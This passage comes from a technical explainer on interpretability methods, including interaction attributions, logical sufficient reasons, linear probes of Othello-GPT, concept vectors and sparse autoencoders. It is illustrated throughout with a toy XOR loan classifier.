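Ana, whom the classifier refuses, has a = 1 and b = 0. One way to treat an unknown input is to average over its possible values. This gives four outputs for her:

- neither input known: v(∅) = (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5
- only a known: v(a) = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5
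- only b known: v(b) = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5
- both known: v(ab) = 1

Revealing a first changes nothing, and revealing it second adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The same holds for b. The interaction of the pair is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is the entire difference between Ana's value and the average, and the Shapley values split it equally between a and b.

Unlike the slopes, the Shapley values show that both inputs matter to Ana's result, but they do not show that the inputs act together. The weighted sum 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5b has no interaction, yet it would also give Ana a value of 1 and two Shapley values of 0.25. On the full score, s = 2 − 3c + 2y, address and employer each contribute −0.75 for Ana and her lack of a steady income contributes −1, which together account for the drop from the average score of 1.5 to her −1. A letter based on these numbers would say that keeping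 her employer counted against her, which is true only because she has moved house.

### The choice of baseline

Another way to treat an unknown input is to replace it with a fixed reference value, called a baseline. If the baseline is "no changes", an applicant who has changed both address and employer has v(∅) = 0, v(a) = 1, v(b) = 1 and v(ab) = 0. Revealing a first adds 1 and revealing it second subtracts 1, so its Shapley value is 0, as is b's. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. A list of single-input scores would show two zeros, even though each change raises or lowers the output by 1, depending on whether the other has been revealed.

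With the same baseline, Ana's scores look quite different. She differs from it only in her address, so a gets all the credit and there is no interaction. Her results for c under each possible baseline are:

| Baseline | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| no changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| address only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| employer only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| both changes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
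| average of the four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An interaction between two inputs can appear only if the case differs from the baseline in both of them. Ana's case differs in both from one of the four baselines. An auditor who used any of the other three would find no sign of XOR in her case. The last row repeats the earlier results, because averaging out an unknown input is the same as averaging over baselines.

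*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes a third treatment, which averages an unknown input only over cases that agree with the known inputs. This matches the ordinary average only if the inputs are independent. Suppose half the applicants have changed address, half have changed employer, and the two answers agree in 80% of the records, so c averages 0.2. If we draw Ana's unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, v(a) and v(b) are both 0.5 and the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2. If we draw them only from records that match the known input, v(a) and v(b) are both 0.2 and the interaction is 0.8. Both Shapley values are 0.4 either way.

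Both interactions are valid. The first describes how the classifier responds to altered forms, including combinations that few people have, and the second describes how it classifies the people who actually apply. But a reported interaction is incomplete without an explanation of how unknown inputs were handled, since that changed the answer fourfold in this example.

### Scores for pairs and larger sets

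The interaction used so far is a special case of the Harsanyi dividend, another quantity from game theory. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes it as the extra benefit that a set of inputs brings together, beyond what its members bring alone or in smaller groups. The formula adds and subtracts the outputs for all subsets, a procedure called inclusion-exclusion:

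I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

For one input the dividend is v(a) − v(∅), and for a pair it is the interaction calculated above. The dividends of all non-empty sets add up to the full output minus v(∅). *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) applies the formula to neural networks by replacing absent inputs with baseline values. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) explains that if each dividend is divided equally among the inputs in its set, an input's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. For the applicant with both changes, the Shapley value of a is its own dividend of 1 plus half of the pair's −2, which is 0.

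With three inputs, the dividends again depend on whether we compute them for the score or the decision. Suppose we compare an applicant who has both changes and a steady income with one for whom a, b and y are all 0. For the score, the dividends are −3 for a, −3 for b, 2 for y and 6 for a and b together, and the rest are zero. For the decision, counting approval as 1, they are −1 for a, −1 for b, 0 for y, 2 for a and b, 1 for a and y, 1 for b and y, and −2 for all three. The three-way term appears only because the final threshold makes c irrelevant for people with a steady income.

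Interaction indices condense long lists of dividends, which are hard to read. The Shapley interaction index measures how strongly two inputs interact on average, over different sets of other known inputs. In the decision just described, a and b have an interaction of 2 when y is unknown and 0 when it is known, so their index is 1. Adding these pair scores to the Shapley values does not generally give the output. The Shapley–Taylor index gives a complete account using only sets up to a chosen maximum size, such as pairs. It keeps the dividends of smaller sets unchanged and divides those of larger sets equally among their subsets of the maximum size. The pair a and b then gets 2 − 2/3 = 4/3, and the single and pair scores add up exactly to the change in the decision.

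Integrated Hessians is a method for inputs that vary continuously. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case and adds up the slope of the output with respect to one input along the way. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, obtain the same pair scores by applying Integrated Gradients twice, once for each input. For two different inputs i and j, the score is

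(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt

where x̃ is the baseline and the second derivative is the one at the point x̃ + st(x − x̃). The score measures how much one input alters the slope for the other along the path. The scores for all ordered pairs, including each input paired with itself, add up to the difference between the two outputs.

The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, so a direct calculation would give a and b an interaction of 0. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) avoids this in its own interaction measure by replacing each ReLU with a similar smooth curve during the analysis. If we do the same for the applicant with both changes and a baseline of none, the Integrated Hessians score for c approaches −(ln 2)/2, about −0.35, as the curve approaches the ReLU. This score comes entirely from the middle of the path,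 where a and b are both 0.5, a combination no applicant can have. The method also needs the model's derivatives, which an outside auditor may be unable to obtain.

### Interactions in loan and insurance models

Najafi and colleagues tested whether the score for a single input can come entirely from an interaction. They generated artificial loan records in which the outcome depended on annual income, loan purpose, and the product of the applicant's credit history length and number of recent credit inquiries. Neither factor in the product had a noticeable linear effect of its own. The researchers then generated a second set of records without the inquiries or the product, and trained a separate network on each set. The SHAP importance of credit history was 7.56 in the first network, similar to that of loan purpose, and 0.44 in the second.

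We therefore can't tell from a score of 7.56 whether credit history acts alone. The experiment is less informative about the effect of removing an input from an existing model, because the second outcome did not depend on credit history and the second network had nothing to learn from it. The same would happen with c. If the four combinations were equally common, a network that received only a could do no better than always output 0.5, and a would have no importance.

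In another artificial loan dataset, a linear model explained less than 1% of the variation in the outcome. The researchers used the curvature and interaction scores of a small network to choose two new inputs, the square of the debt-to-income ratio and the product of loan purpose and recent inquiries. A linear model with these inputs added explained about 70%. Knowing which inputs interact can therefore be enough to recode the data so that a linear rule works much better, even if nobody knows how the network combines them.

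Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, separates an input's standalone effect from its interaction with the other inputs. For each of many records drawn from the training data, Oh runs the model on four versions: the full case, the case with one input replaced by the record's value, the record with that input taken from the case, and the unchanged record. The difference between the first two outputs is the input's effect in context, and the difference between the last two is its standalone effect. Oh subtracts the standalone effect from the effect in context to get the interaction, then averages the interaction over the records.

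One model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), predicted medical insurance charges. Smoking had the largest effect of any input, and most of that effect was standalone. For smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, the interaction added an average of 7,198 dollars to the effect of smoking. For smokers below 30, it subtracted an average of 8,804 dollars. The first average comes from only seven people, so its exact size is uncertain. Only the interaction changes sign here. An index below 30 weakens the effect of smoking, whereas in XOR changing one input reverses the effect of changing the other.

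Oh also shows that two quite different situations can have the same interaction. Suppose two inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and each counts as "high" above 0.5. If the output is 1 when at least one input is high, then when both are high, either would have been enough, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. If the output is 1 only when both inputs are high, then when only the first is high, the second is blocking it, and the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. In Oh's tests on trained models, rules based only on the interaction and the input's own score never distinguished these situations. Rules that also used the effect of the remaining inputs identified each situation about three times in four. Oh's method was slightly less accurate than existing indices at finding which pairs interact.

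### Searching through hundreds of inputs

A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ sets of inputs to test. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that common tools for scoring interactions therefore stop at about 20 inputs, and introduces a method that can handle about 1,000. In one example, a film review includes the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the two words together.

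SPEX masks some of the words, replacing them with a neutral marker, and runs the model again. It describes the outputs as a sum of parity terms, one for each set of inputs. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by +1 if an even number of the inputs in its set are present, or by −1 if an odd number are. XOR needs only a constant and one parity term. For the applicant with both changes and a baseline of none, c = 0.5 − 0.5 × (parity of a and b), and the terms for a alone and b alone have coefficients of zero.

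The method relies on sparsity, the observation that only a few coefficients are large for real models and texts. This lets it avoid testing every set, in three steps:

- It chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of groups, and the outputs reveal only the total of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups will contain just one large coefficient.
- It repeats the measurement with some inputs switched from present to masked or the reverse. Switching one input reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes it, so the changes of sign reveal which inputs belong to the large coefficient in a group. Switching inputs one at a time would take n repetitions. SPEX takes its switching patterns from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, and the number of repetitions then grows only with the logarithm of n.
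- It subtracts the coefficients it has identified from the other groups, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of those, and continues until it finds no more.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering collections. They randomly masked parts of each input and measured how much of the resulting variation in the model's output each explanation could reproduce. For long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each part of the input a single score.

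For 100 inputs, SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs, and calculates the parity coefficients from the trees. It also relies on a pattern in which, if a set of inputs has a large coefficient, the sets formed by removing one input usually do too. In samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, on average more than 80% of these smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients.

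"Exactly one change" lacks this regularity. In the loan score, the pair a and b has a large coefficient, but neither input has one alone. A decision tree usually chooses each split for its immediate gain, and splitting on a or b alone gains nothing. Chance differences in a limited sample of masks may still lead a tree to split on one and then the other, so ProxySPEX could find the pair. But the shortcut does not help with a pure XOR, and we cannot tell from an average over language tasks how often a model depends on one.

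### AND-OR interactions in language models

A series of papers makes a stronger claim, that a short list of interactions accounts for what a language model does with a given prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the list at 50 to 150 interactions. Each AND interaction adds a fixed amount to the model's confidence in one particular next word if all the words in its set are present, and each OR interaction adds its amount if at least one is. In one example, "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to the confidence in "variation". The paper reports that a sum of such terms closely matches the model's confidence under every combination of masked words.

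The number is less impressive because it covers only ten words from each prompt. To save computing time, the researchers picked ten meaningful words at random and treated only those as inputs. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, which allows about 2,000 AND and OR terms, so 50 to 150 is roughly 2.5% to 7.5% of the possible terms. The count does not include interactions that involve the rest of the prompt.

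If we keep all the Harsanyi dividends, the match is exact for any function, even a table of random numbers, because the formula just rewrites the 2ⁿ outputs as 2ⁿ other numbers. Only the shortness of the list is evidence about the model, and part of that shortness comes from the fitting. The split between AND and OR terms is not unique, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) describes choosing it with a procedure that favours short lists. For the applicant with both changes, c can be written as three AND terms (1 for a, 1 for b and −2 for the pair), as one OR term of 1 and one AND term of −1, or as a constant and a single parity term. The number of terms needed for the same function therefore depends partly on which kinds of term we use.

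The same paper warns that small noise in the output may significantly affect the interactions, especially those among many inputs. For example, the dividend of a ten-word set adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each output has an independent error of the same typical size, the dividend's typical error is 32 times as large.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), who use and defend the method, provide evidence in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that interactions can be unstable. They gave language models multiple-choice questions in two formats with only trivial differences, such as "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". They counted an interaction as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In the examples they describe, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the model chose the same answer in both formats.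 When the answer changed, about half of the large interactions changed sign. In one question, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' internal logic is unstable. The decomposition could also be unstable, producing two different lists for a model that processes both formats in much the same way. Interactions among many words were the most sensitive, as we would expect if noise contributed. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but either way, a list obtained from one wording is a poor guide to the patterns a model uses in general.

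Comparing models may help identify which interactions are worth attention. When Lou and colleagues gave the same prompt to two models, the models shared between 2 and 22 interactions on average, and between 58 and 78 appeared in only one of them. The shared interactions involved fewer words and mostly pushed the output in the same direction, while the rest largely cancelled each other out. The researchers suggest that the unshared interactions may behave like noise. If so, the prediction does not depend on most of the 50 to 150 interactions on a typical list.

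### Sufficient reasons

Some methods use logic instead of averages. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) describes two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason explains why the classifier made a decision, and a necessary reason explains why it did not make another one. For yes/no inputs, a sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, where "minimal" means that dropping any fact breaks the guarantee. A necessary reason is a minimal set of facts that we could change to get a different decision.

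*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of a loan classifier that accepts only people who have a job and are either male or property owners. Alice has a job, rents a flat in the city centre and is refused. The sufficient reason for the refusal is that she is not male and owns no property, because given those two facts, changing her job or address would not change the result. Each fact is also a necessary reason, because changing it alone would get her accepted.

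For Ana, we can check the three facts on her form one by one:

- Without the fact that she has changed address, the guarantee fails, because the classifier approves applicants with no changes.
- Without the fact that she has kept her employer, it fails, because the classifier approves applicants with both changes.
- Without the fact that she has no steady income, it fails, because the classifier approves everyone who has one.

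Ana's only sufficient reason is therefore the complete form: changed address, same employer, no steady income. Each of the three facts is also a necessary reason by itself. This analysis needs no baseline, and it corrects the impression the Shapley values gave by showing that Ana's address and employer count against her only in combination.

A sufficient reason depends on which cases we consider possible. Liu and Lorini allow for rules that exclude some combinations of inputs. If nobody could change both address and employer, anyone who changed address would have kept the same employer, so Ana's sufficient reason would shrink to "changed address, no steady income".

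Even a complete list of sufficient reasons does not include the category "exactly one change". The classifier refuses applicants for two reasons, "changed address, same employer, no steady income" and "same address, changed employer, no steady income". Its three reasons for approval are "steady income", "same address, same employer" and "changed address, changed employer". Each reason can only join facts about single inputs with "and", so it can describe one way of having exactly one change but not the whole category. A reader may notice that both reasons for refusal involve exactly one change, but the classifier need not represent that category.

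### Different models with the same outputs

An interaction shows that inputs act jointly on the output, but not that the model has an internal variable for their combination. The second invented classifier has no variable for "exactly one change" but makes the same eight decisions as the original, so every dividend, index and sufficient reason that we calculate from those decisions is the same for both.

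Using scores instead of decisions would distinguish these two models, but it would not always distinguish a model that contains the category from one that doesn't. A lookup table of the original classifier's eight scores has exactly the same interactions on the score, but it never groups applicants who have changed only address with those who have changed only employer. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among the standards for attribution methods, which requires a method to give the same attributions to models that compute the same function. This requirement is reasonable for dividing credit among inputs, but methods that meet it cannot tell us which of two equivalent models contains a category.

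Liu and Lorini acknowledge that their framework has a related limit. It describes a classifier only by its inputs and output, without the intermediate variables of a neural network. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues likewise present ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, and leave how the model computes with them to research on its internals.

A model with hundreds of inputs probably can't store every case, which is a good argument against its being a lookup table. But this limit doesn't show that the model has to form general categories to save space, because it doesn't rule out the second classifier, which has two hidden units just like the original.

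## Finding the category inside the network

The two invented loan classifiers make the same eight decisions, so we have to examine their hidden units to find out which one contains "exactly one change". In the original classifier, the category is the value c = h1 − 2·h2. If we use h1 and h2 as coordinates, the applicants fall on three points, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the linear rule h1 − 2·h2 > 0.5 separates (1, 0), where the applicants with exactly one change fall, from the other two. No threshold on either unit alone can identify the category, and no linear rule over the inputs can express it.

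The ReLU causes this. Before it acts, the two weighted sums are a + b and a + b − 1, which put the applicants at (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). These points lie on a straight line with the category in the middle, and no linear rule can separate the middle of a line from both ends. The ReLU moves (0, −1) to (0, 0), so the line bends at (1, 0).

We can also describe c as a direction in the activations, with coordinates (1, −2). To find how far an applicant lies along this direction, we multiply the applicant's first activation by 1 and the second by −2, then add the results. Most methods for finding categories inside networks look for such directions.

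### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally store information this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022. It distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are.

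A single counterexample refutes the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and set of inputs. They also separate two claims. The formation claim is that a weighted sum of the layer's activations, plus a constant, predicts the feature with an average error below a stated limit. The use claim is that changing this representation changes the model's output accordingly. In the loan classifier's hidden layer, "no changes" passes only the formation test, while "exactly one change" passes both.

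A linear pattern that holds on one set of inputs may fail on another. An early example is arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". With one set of word vectors, GloVe, this arithmetic gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Whether a linear pattern exists also depends on the feature. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Merullo and colleagues on two language models, in which a linear map led from countries to their capitals but not from companies to their chief executives. Linear maps tended to appear for pairs that often occurred together in the training text, though it is not known whether the frequency causes them.

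The proofs that training favours linear directions apply to the last layer, while probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers. The proofs therefore do not justify using linear methods in other layers, although researchers often cite the linear representation hypothesis for that purpose.

### Black, white, mine and yours

The best-known test of the hypothesis uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on an 8 × 8 board, and a new stone flips any of the opponent's stones that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. The model received only lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves. Its first choice was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. Memory alone cannot explain this, because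 the rate was only 0.02% for a version whose training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes never got their error below 20%, while probes with a hidden layer got theirs as low as 1.7%. The model therefore seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

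Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and changed the labels. Their probes had to predict whether a stone belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the accuracies across the layers:

| Probe | Labels | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
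| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| Linear, untrained model | baseline | 33.9% | 37.0% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%, and finds that a linear probe succeeds even in a one-layer Othello model.

The two codings are related by XOR. A stone is "yours" when either it is black or Black is to move, but not both. Likewise, a stone is black when either it is "yours" or Black is to move, but not both. The same relation holds between a, b and d on the loan application form, where each is the XOR of the other two. If the model stores "yours" and the turn as separate directions, no linear rule over those two can recover the colour. The model could have computed the colour as well, and Marks found such XORs readable in a language model,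 but linear probes could not find the colour in Othello-GPT.

The low scores in the first row may not reflect any information about colour. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and whether a square is empty is a linear function of the moves played so far. A probe that identified empty squares perfectly and guessed the colour of the filled ones at random would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes scored 75%, and Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 77% to 80%.

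A model that predicts moves for both players needs to know only whose stones are whose, although someone watching the game would naturally label them black and white. Swapping the colour of every stone and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes an earlier experiment that supports this explanation. A linear probe for colour trained only on Black's turns, or only on White's, was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once its output was reversed. This fits because whether a stone is "yours" is the XOR of its colour and the turn, so when the turn is fixed, it is the colour or its opposite. Nanda speculates that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe read off "yours" and the turn, then computed their XOR to get the colour. If so, they were right that the model tracks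 the board, but the step that seemed nonlinear took place in the probe.

The model also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 game positions and added a direction to the activations to flip one stone from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which repeatedly adjusts the activations until a nonlinear probe gives the desired answer, left 0.12.

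The model probably relies on more than the board. In the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Yet flipping a stone changed the predictions in these positions, and errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with simpler ones for nearly full boards.

They also doubt that "linear" has a meaning independent of our choice of features. They imagine a unit in a physics model whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The unit represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and the law of gravity uses squared distance. The same point applied to the loan form, where the choice of inputs decided which categories were linear. The choice is less arbitrary inside a network, though, because the next layer starts by taking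 weighted sums, so the model can use a category that is already linear there without further processing.

### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe assumes that a flat surface in the activations divides the category from everything else. Both kinds of probe require researchers to think of the right category first. In the Othello case, it took a second team to do so.

A nonlinear probe can also find categories with curved boundaries, but it may do the work it was meant to detect. With two hidden units, it could compute "exactly one change" directly from a and b on the application form, before any network had processed them. Nanda points out that in the extreme case, a probe could recover the list of moves from Othello-GPT and work out the board from scratch. (A theorem discussed in the next section shows how little remains of such claims when the nonlinear maps are unlimited.)

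To test whether the probe was working out the board itself, Li and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of the model with random weights. The nonlinear probes had an error rate of about 26% on this copy, barely lower than that of the linear probes, but as low as 1.7% on the trained model. The probe therefore could not work out the board from scrambled moves alone, and the model must have learned most of the computation in training.

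Another check is the control task, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced for probes of grammatical categories. Researchers assign a random label to each type of input, such as each word, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The idea is that the network can't have learned random labels, so any success comes from the probe's own training. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with a hidden layer, but more selective.

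In the loan classifier, a linear probe would have zero selectivity when compared with a control task. The hidden layer has only three distinct points, and they do not lie on one line, so a linear rule can divide them in all eight possible ways. The probe can therefore learn any random labelling of the three groups as easily as "exactly one change". Low selectivity makes the probe's success weak evidence for a category, but it doesn't show that the category is absent, since this classifier does use it.

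*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that accuracy on the control task depends on the model as well as the probe. When the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one, accuracy on the control task also fell substantially. The trained model's activations apparently made even the random labels easier to learn, perhaps because they keep different words further apart. Selectivity then compares two tasks that both benefit from the model, and a rich representation can lower it by making the control task easier.

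Recent experiments use controls that target the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed activations in a language model's step-by-step reasoning. A probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning, if later activations are more often successful. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels. The average advantage was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For one task in *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes recovered parity, the extension of XOR to many inputs, from the models' activations with an accuracy of at least 0.9997. With shuffled labels, their accuracy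 stayed between 0.498 and 0.502. These controls make it very unlikely that the probes only memorised their examples, but they don't test whether the models use what the probes found.

### Concept vectors

Concept activation vectors use a linear probe to measure how a concept influences a model's output. Researchers train the probe to separate the activations of examples with the concept from those without it, then take the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary. They then calculate how much the model's output would change if the activations moved a small step in this direction. If the output would rise for most inputs of a class, they conclude that the concept counts in favour of that class.

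Suppose we fit a probe for "exactly one change" to the loan classifier's hidden units, using the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups. That boundary runs parallel to the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1), so the probe's vector points along (1, −2), the direction of c. The score depends on the hidden units through −3·h1 + 6·h2, so a step of length 1 along the vector changes it by (−3 − 12)/√5, or about −6.7. The negative sign is correct, because the category counts against an applicant.

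The classifier does not use the category "no changes", but the category's concept vector suggests that having no changes counts in an applicant's favour. The nearest other point to (0, 0) is (1, 0), so the vector is (−1, 0), and a step of length 1 along it raises the score by 3. The derivative is correct, but the step leads from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), which no applicant can produce. A concept vector can therefore make an unused category appear to matter because its direction overlaps with one that the model does use.

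The method also assumes that a concept has the same direction in every context, which is not true of "changed address" in the loan classifier. Adding a change of address moves the hidden activations by (1, 0) if the applicant has kept the same employer and by (1, 1) otherwise. These directions are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.71. Before the ReLU, both movements are (1, 1), so the cosine is 1. The ReLU makes the XOR readable, but it also makes the direction for "changed address" depend on whether the applicant has changed employers.

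Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study this cosine in theory. Their example has two colours and two shapes, and they compare the direction from circle to square among red figures with the same direction among blue ones. They describe each set of data by the strength of its components. One component separates squares from circles, and another separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles, which is the XOR of shape and colour. If ν is the strength of the XOR component divided by that of the shape component, the cosine is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For a simple linear network, they prove that it ends training at

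(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the targets, the outputs that the network must learn. The cosine reaches 1 if either of them has no XOR component. If both ratios are 0.25, it ends at 0.6.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks with either of two common nonlinear functions, including the ReLU, the cosine is lower after the function than before it, as in the loan classifier. They found the same pattern in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the nonlinear functions made linear probes transfer better to new contexts. So a probe may work better on the weighted sums than on the activations that follow them. But a network cannot compute an XOR without nonlinear functions, so the loss of alignment is partly a side effect of what makes such categories possible.

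### Concept regions

A concept activation region need not have a flat boundary. An activation belongs to the region if it is more similar to examples of the concept than to counterexamples. One possible measure of the similarity between two activations is e raised to minus the square of the distance between them.

Suppose the loan classifier had only the unit h1, with values 0, 1 and 2. No single threshold on h1 separates 1 from both 0 and 2, but a region around 1 does. At h1 = 1, the similarity to the concept is 1 and the average similarity to the two counterexamples is 0.37, so the difference is positive. At 0 and at 2, the similarity to the concept is 0.37 and the average similarity to the counterexamples is 0.51, so the difference is negative.

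Because of this flexibility, a concept region, like a nonlinear probe, can pick out a category that the network has not computed. If we apply the formula to the inputs a and b instead of the hidden units, the difference is +0.2 for both kinds of applicant with exactly one change and −0.2 for the others, so the formula already separates the category in the application data. A concept region in a late layer is therefore evidence about the network only if the same method does worse on the inputs or on an untrained copy.

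A region for a concept must also exclude examples without that concept. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits each concept with a capsule, the set of activations that lie within some angle of the concept's average direction and have a length between two limits. It used 50 examples to fit each capsule and another 50 to test it. Across about 260,000 capsules in image and language models, 94.3% of the test examples fell inside. But the capsules for 1,000 visual concepts, such as objects in photographs, contained nearly as many images without the concept as with it. In an equal mix of the two, 50.4% of the images inside a capsule had the concept in the image part of Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with the 50% expected if the capsule didn't separate them at all. Since these capsules contained 94.6% of the images with the concept, they must also have contained about 93% of those without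 it. For groups of related words in a language model, the share of examples inside a capsule that belonged to the concept was 78.6%.

Tang and colleagues fit the capsule's limits to the most extreme examples, so a single unusual photograph can widen the whole capsule. This probably explains part of the overlap. Their main purpose is to follow how concepts move during training. But without the overlap figure, high coverage is almost no evidence that a model separates a concept from others.

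### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder tries to find features without any. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a large list, its dictionary, using only a few of them for each input. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the quantity that training minimises:

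‖x − D·ReLU(E·x)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in ReLU(E·x))

Here x is the list of activations, the matrix E turns it into feature activations, and the matrix D turns these back into an approximation of x. The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises every feature in use, and λ sets the size of that penalty. In practice, researchers replace the count of active features with a smoother quantity that a training algorithm can handle. We compute a feature's activation on a given input by multiplying x by the feature's row of E and applying the ReLU. The feature's column of D is the direction it adds to the approximation. A person or another model then has to look at the inputs that activate the feature most and decide what to call it.

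We can work out a sparse autoencoder for the loan classifier by hand. Take two features:

f1 = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2), which adds the direction (1, 0)

f2 = ReLU(h2), which adds the direction (2, 1)

Applicants with no changes activate neither feature, those with one change activate only f1, and those with both activate only f2. The two features together reproduce all the hidden activations exactly. The original units h1 and h2 would too, but both are active for applicants with both changes. Over the eight applicants, the units are active 8 times in total and the new features only 6 times, so the new features incur a smaller penalty. Feature f1 equals c, so the autoencoder has found the category without a label, in a layer where no single unit represents it.

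The autoencoder could just as well have missed the category that the model uses. If the hidden layer stays the same but the score becomes 2 − 3(h1 − h2) + 2y, the classifier uses the category "at least one change", because h1 − h2 is 1 for all applicants in it. The autoencoder's loss depends only on the hidden activations, so it still produces features for "exactly one change" and "both changes" but none for "at least one change", which is f1 + f2.

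This example illustrates a problem called absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive in cases that a more specific feature already covers. This happens because training penalizes using two features more than using one. Anyone who looked at f1 in the modified classifier might take it for "at least one change" with a strange exception. In a related problem, feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one category among several narrower features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists both among the failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that never activate, duplicates, and dictionaries that change when training starts from different random numbers. The last failure casts particular doubt on the claim that a dictionary lists the model's own categories, since the model is the same each time.

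The loss also doesn't compare the trained model with an untrained one. Random weights preserve some of the structure of the inputs, as the probes of the untrained Othello-GPT showed, and an autoencoder could find recognisable features in that structure alone. A recognisable feature is therefore not by itself evidence that the network learned it.

### Circles

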